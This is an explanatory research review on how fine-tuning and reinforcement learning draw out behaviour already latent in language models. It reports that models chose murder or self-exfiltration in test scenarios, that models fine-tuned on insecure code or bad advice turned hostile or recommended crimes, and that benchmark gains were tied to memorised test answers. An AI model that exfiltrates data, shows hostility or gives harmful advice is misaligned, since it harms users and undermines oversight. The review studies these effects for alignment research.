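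In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), both models went through further training on ordinary instructions, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. The researchers tracked how often each model chose murder or exfiltration (copying something out of a system without permission) in test scenarios. They measured *wash-out*, the share of the earlier improvement that had disappeared:

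W = (A − A₀) / (A_q − A₀)

A is the current rate of such choices, A₀ is the rate before the further training, and A_q is the rate in the original Qwen model. At their worst points, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement and the model with midtraining had lost 39%. If both models had started at a rate of 5% and the original model's rate were 40%, their rates would have risen to about 36% and 19%, respectively.

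That is a large difference, but it comes from one seed, and the models were not matched beforehand. In a separate test, the midtrained model made bad choices 4.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the other. The midtrained model had also received more training related to the specification, so its advantage could come from the amount of training as well as the midtraining stage. The loss looks like elasticity, the return to pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues described. But the further training used the original model's own answers, which could have retaught the old behaviour.

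De la Fuente and Conmy also found that mixing works better than training in separate blocks. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers had lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 48%. Training on about 3,000 of Qwen's own responses to ordinary instructions largely restored the score, regardless of timing. The rate of bad choices stayed at 4% when the researchers mixed these responses in from the start, but returned to 41%, about the same as in the original model, when they added them afterwards. The 41% figure comes from an older run that differed in other ways, though those differences probably don't explain so large a gap.

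Midtraining doesn't always leave a lasting advantage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 2,500 documents that link AI with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

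Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. They suggest that the order of training may explain this, since their model had already learned to follow instructions before it saw the documents. They also used far less data, with about 5 million tokens of documents compared with at least 500 million in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Their initial comparison between documents and questions is also uneven, because the model trained on questions learned from only 190,000 relevant tokens.

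### Transfer to new situations and survival of later training

A behaviour that appears in many new situations can still disappear with further training. The animal-welfare model did well on questions unlike its training documents, but its lead vanished after 5,000 unrelated examples. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' safety copy kept more of its refusals under several kinds of further training, but tests of sycophancy and other traits showed no consistent effect.

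Some of the best-known work on alignment training mainly studies how well trained behaviour generalizes to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training a model on the reasons for a behaviour can make the behaviour generalize better than training on examples alone. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, examines generalization from midtraining. Good generalization in either case would not show how much of a behaviour remains after another stage of training.

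De la Fuente and Conmy reproduced the effect of reasons on a small scale. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics answers in which the final result appeared in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer began with a first-person statement that the final answer always goes in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%. The researchers could not explain this result, but it means the stated reason accounts for only part of the improvement. They tested whether behaviour survives later training only in the models trained on impermanence, so it is still unknown whether a behaviour taught with reasons also lasts longer.

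## Insecure code and random rewards: small or uninformative training with large effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that is absent from its examples. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it hostile to people in conversations about other subjects. Other researchers raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points using random rewards. The examples and rewards contain very little information about these changes, so most of each change must come from the model's state before training.

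### A model trained to write insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

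According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on the control datasets, which contained secure code or insecure code framed as educational. Training on code, even flawed code, is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which appeared when the user hadn't asked for the flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not.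 When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

A version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect can't be mainly a loss of safety training or a return to behaviour it had suppressed. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A reward is a single number and can't describe a hostile character, so Wang and colleagues suggest the training draws on something the model already represents.

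In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used an even smaller training signal. They gave models 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four numbered responses, and trained them to output only the number of a response typical of depression. They trained other copies to pick responses typical of paranoia. A choice among four options contains at most 2 bits, so the 1,000 target numbers contain at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Afterwards the models completed open-ended sentences more negatively, and the two kinds of training had partly different effects. The numbers could have these effects because the models already understood the responses that the numbers referred to.

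### A feature for morally questionable characters

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote.

Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most influential, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned about morally questionable characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to take on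 a character who would give such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. This is a kind of cryptic variation, since the change appeared in the model's internal activity before it appeared in its answers.

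Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They compared *misalignment directions*, the average differences in internal activity that go with misaligned answers. In one OLMo model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This should not have happened if every dataset activated the same persona.

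The disagreement is partly one of degree. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and that insecure code was the most distinctive. Models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A persona may usefully summarise what several datasets have in common in GPT-4o without being the cause of misbehaviour in every model.

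### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code usually changes its behaviour in other ways too, although it could fit the examples by learning only to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that the general solution, which includes these wider changes, is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the examples with a small change to the weights, and a stable one continues to fit them when the weights are disturbed.

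The narrow rule may be harder to learn because it contains an extra condition. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice, but only about medicine" if the model already has a general representation of bad advice. Which rule is simpler depends on what the model has already learned, as with the two possible rules for refusing to help with chemical weapons.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing how the step size rose and fell. None of their schedules gave noticeably better behaviour on other subjects at the same training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods may still produce a narrow solution.

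### Legs in place of antennae

Flies with certain mutations in the gene *Antennapedia* grow legs where their antennae should be. Mutations that turn one body part into another are called *homeotic*. *Antennapedia* is normally active in the thorax, where it helps the middle segment develop correctly, but these mutations also switch it on in the head. The gene regulates many other genes, which build legs in every normal fly, but it doesn't contain a plan of a leg itself.

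In emergent misalignment too, a small change produces something elaborate and recognisable in the wrong place, because the means of producing it already existed. The "toxic persona" feature would correspond to the gene, and the hostile character to the leg.

But the two cases differ in three ways. An affected fly's antennae can be fully replaced by legs, whereas Betley and colleagues' model still answered about four questions in five acceptably. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour rather than the same complete character. Finally, a little more training can largely reverse emergent misalignment, but an adult fly can't turn the leg back into an antenna.

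*Pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects several traits, is a less striking comparison but probably a better one. The defective pigment gene that gives a mammal a white coat also changes the route of some nerve fibres from the eyes to the brain, because pigment cells influence how those fibres grow. Someone who saw only the white coat would not expect the change in the nerves. A pleiotropic gene can also affect some traits more than others, which is closer to what researchers see in fine-tuned models.

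Neither comparison explains the result by itself. Biologists could explain homeotic mutations once they had found the genes and switched them on elsewhere. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the gene *eyeless* in other parts of developing flies, which then grew eyes on their wings and legs. Wang and colleagues did the corresponding experiment by strengthening the persona feature in a normal model. That experiment supports their explanation independently of any comparison with flies.

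### Predicting how far the change will spread

Pleiotropy is one reason traits are inherited together, and breeders can measure this association before they select. Suppose a breeder selects only for heavier animals. The heritable variance of weight is 4, its covariance with litter size is 3, and the strength of selection on weight is 0.5. By Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Vβ, weight changes by 4 × 0.5 = 2 units and litter size by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units. If the covariance were zero, litter size would not change.

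A network's counterpart is easiest to calculate for a single layer. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that prompt x produces at the layer's input, and let the output be w · h(x), the sum of those numbers multiplied by the weights w. If the output on a training prompt x is too high by e, one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½e² changes the weights by −ηe h(x). The output on another prompt x′ therefore changes by

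Δf(x′) = −ηe h(x) · h(x′)

If both lists have length 1, the other prompt receives 90% of the change made to the training prompt when their cosine similarity is 0.9, and 10% when it is 0.1. This is only a rough guide, because a full network has many layers that all change together. But it suggests that misalignment should be strongest on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts.

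Li and colleagues tested this with 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score how malicious the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so these prompts had not always drawn worse answers.

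This is a real prediction, because Li and colleagues measured distance before the training that produced the misalignment. It is probably weaker for individual questions than the correlation suggests. They averaged the scores of prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out individual differences, and reported the correlation from the layer where it was highest. For three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for malicious answers.

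The measure also uses only the training prompts, not the answers to them. Secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests would therefore give the same distances, although only the insecure ones cause misalignment. Distance can predict where misalignment will appear, but not whether it will appear. A closer counterpart to the breeder's covariance would include the answers. Researchers could calculate the direction in which the new examples would change the weights, then how much a small step in that direction would raise or lower each of several behaviours. If the behaviours ranked the same way after full fine-tuning, the idea of correlated traits would have predicted the result as well as described it.

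Zhang and colleagues used the models' internal activity before harmful fine-tuning to predict their scores on individual questions afterwards, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation. But they had to fit the predictor to scores from the fine-tuned models, so someone would need to fine-tune a model and test it on some questions before predicting its scores on others. They point out that the original model can't be the whole explanation, because different datasets led the same model to misbehave on different questions.

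### Reversal with a few examples

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code on secure code instead, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

After somewhat longer training, the copy trained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. Health advice had stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects but had undone less of the original training. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also remained slightly above their original level after 180 steps. A low score on the 44 prompts therefore does not prove that the model has returned to its earlier state.

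*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore alignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. This doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, but it shows that the speed of a reversal can depend on a feature of the data that no one meant to vary.

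### Mathematics scores after random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training in mathematics. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
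|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the model itself gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers, whatever they contained) | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers worked nearly as well as rewarding right ones. The researchers suggest this is because many of the wrong answers were close to correct, so most of the reasoning behind them was sound. That can't explain the effect of random rewards, which have no connection with the answers.

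Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, usually gained little from the same random or wrong rewards, or got worse. Even Qwen gained much less on problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data had been collected. Rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's gain to a habit. In 65% of its answers the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28%. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this would have raised the score to

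0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28 ≈ 59.5%

which is a gain of about 10 points. The habit could therefore account for about half of the 21 points. An experiment supports a causal role for it. When the researchers made the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training.

Writing code helps only a model that is good at it. A version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin with the sentence about Python lowered its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that strengthens a model's most common behaviour will therefore help some models and harm others.

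### How random rewards can push in one direction

Random rewards might be expected to cancel out. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and gives each answer an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. With random rewards, any answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one.

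Shao and colleagues proposed that the cancellation fails because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Usually, once the probability has risen or fallen by 20%, further pushes in the same direction have no effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favours tokens that are already likely. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks upward pushes on this token. It does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token with probability 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such advantage.

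When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by luck. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees about the mechanism, arguing that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, the 2025 paper also claims that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal and that random rewards can help strong models outside the Qwen family. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

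### Whether Qwen had seen the test

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed no problems word for word.

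The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, rewarding accurate answers steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards had no reliable effect, and rewarding inaccurate answers made its performance collapse. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall memorised answers rather than reason better.

The evidence that Qwen had seen the test is very strong, so the 21 points don't measure an improvement in mathematical ability. Shao and colleagues acknowledged in a 2026 revision that such gains need not reflect real improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and that it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Perhaps the model had only learned to present its answers in the expected form.

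The result is still relevant to development if Qwen had memorised answers, because the model had already acquired whatever the training brought out, whether that was memorised solutions, a habit of writing code or a way of presenting answers. Memorisation changes the account of what random rewards brought out in Qwen, and it explains why there was less to bring out in Llama, which had memorised far less of the test.

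### The same rewards given to two checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the starting state more directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They collected each checkpoint's answers to newly generated arithmetic problems and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same rewards, 16 times for each combination of answer source and trained checkpoint.

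| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more whichever answers it trained on. Because the problems were new, memorised test answers can't explain this. The average gains are a fairer measure than the best results, because random rewards affect each run differently and the researchers needed the correct answers to know which run had gone well. The later checkpoint's results also varied more, so it may have gained more partly because the same update changes it more, as Springer and colleagues found in models with longer pretraining.

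Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was "dormant", and even correct rewards raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. By the end of pretraining it was "receptive", gaining 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. It was "autodidactic" early in midtraining, when random rewards alone raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points in another set of runs. The evidence for this last stage is not very strong, because the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve midtraining checkpoints and exceeded 10 points at only three.

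The difference between dormant and receptive is better supported, though accuracy before training may not show it. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Waddington's flies also looked alike before the heat shock but responded to it very differently.

The researchers also replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised a checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, but it prompted the model to answer in a way that the updates could strengthen.

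### Dead tissue and a blue dye

Embryologists faced a similar puzzle in the 1930s. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold had moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to the belly side of another. A second nervous system formed there, largely from the host's own cells. The transplanted tissue became known as the organizer, and it seemed to direct the development of the cells around it.

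In 1932 Spemann's group reported that a killed organizer could still induce neural tissue. Johannes Holtfreter then got the same response with dead tissue from many other organs and animals. In 1936 Waddington, working with Joseph Needham and Jean Brachet, induced neural tissue with the dye methylene blue, which can't contain a description of a nervous system. Waddington concluded that much of the explanation lay in the responding cells, and called their readiness to respond *competence*. Embryonic skin is competent to form neural tissue for only a limited time.

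Biologists later distinguished two kinds of signal. An *instructive* signal determines which of several things the cells become, so a different signal would give a different result. A *permissive* signal lets cells do something they are already prepared to do, and many unrelated signals may have the same effect. In the 1990s biologists found out why so little was needed. Proteins called BMPs keep these embryonic cells on the path to becoming skin. To become nerves, the cells mainly need BMPs to be blocked, and the organizer releases other proteins that block them.

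For Qwen on MATH-500, the rewards were largely permissive. Correct, wrong and random rewards all raised the score, and the model's earlier training determined which behaviour they brought out. For the OLMo checkpoint at the end of pretraining, the reward was instructive, because correct rewards greatly changed its arithmetic and random ones hardly affected it. Whether a signal is permissive or instructive therefore depends on the responder as well as the signal.

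A signal can also be partly instructive and partly permissive. Dead tissue and dyes tended to produce poorly organised neural tissue, while a living organizer could produce a nervous system with its parts in order. Similarly, both random and correct rewards at first made Qwen write more code, but only the correct rewards contained information that could take it beyond this existing habit. With further training on correct rewards, the model wrote less code and became better at reasoning in words.

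Emergent misalignment also depends on both the training answers and the existing model. The answers determine the direction of the change, since training on insecure code causes misalignment and training on secure code removes it. How broadly the behaviour changes depends mostly on the model, which already associates one kind of bad conduct with others.

### Stable under one dataset, changed by another

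Betley and colleagues' controls show why a behaviour can't simply be called canalized. GPT-4o's good conduct towards users survived fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code that users had asked for, but it gave way after fine-tuning on the same number of examples with flaws that users hadn't asked for. Someone who had tested only the first two datasets would have called the behaviour very robust.

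Smaller differences in the data also matter. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took 75%. When Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A researcher who used only the rewritten datasets would have judged the same model considerably more robust than one who used only the originals.

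Researchers testing canalization therefore have to choose disturbances that resemble the training whose effects they want to predict. Matching the number of examples and the distance that the weights move is not enough. Lu and colleagues tested their safety copy with preference training and arithmetic, which gives little indication of what 6,000 examples of unrequested insecure code would do to it.
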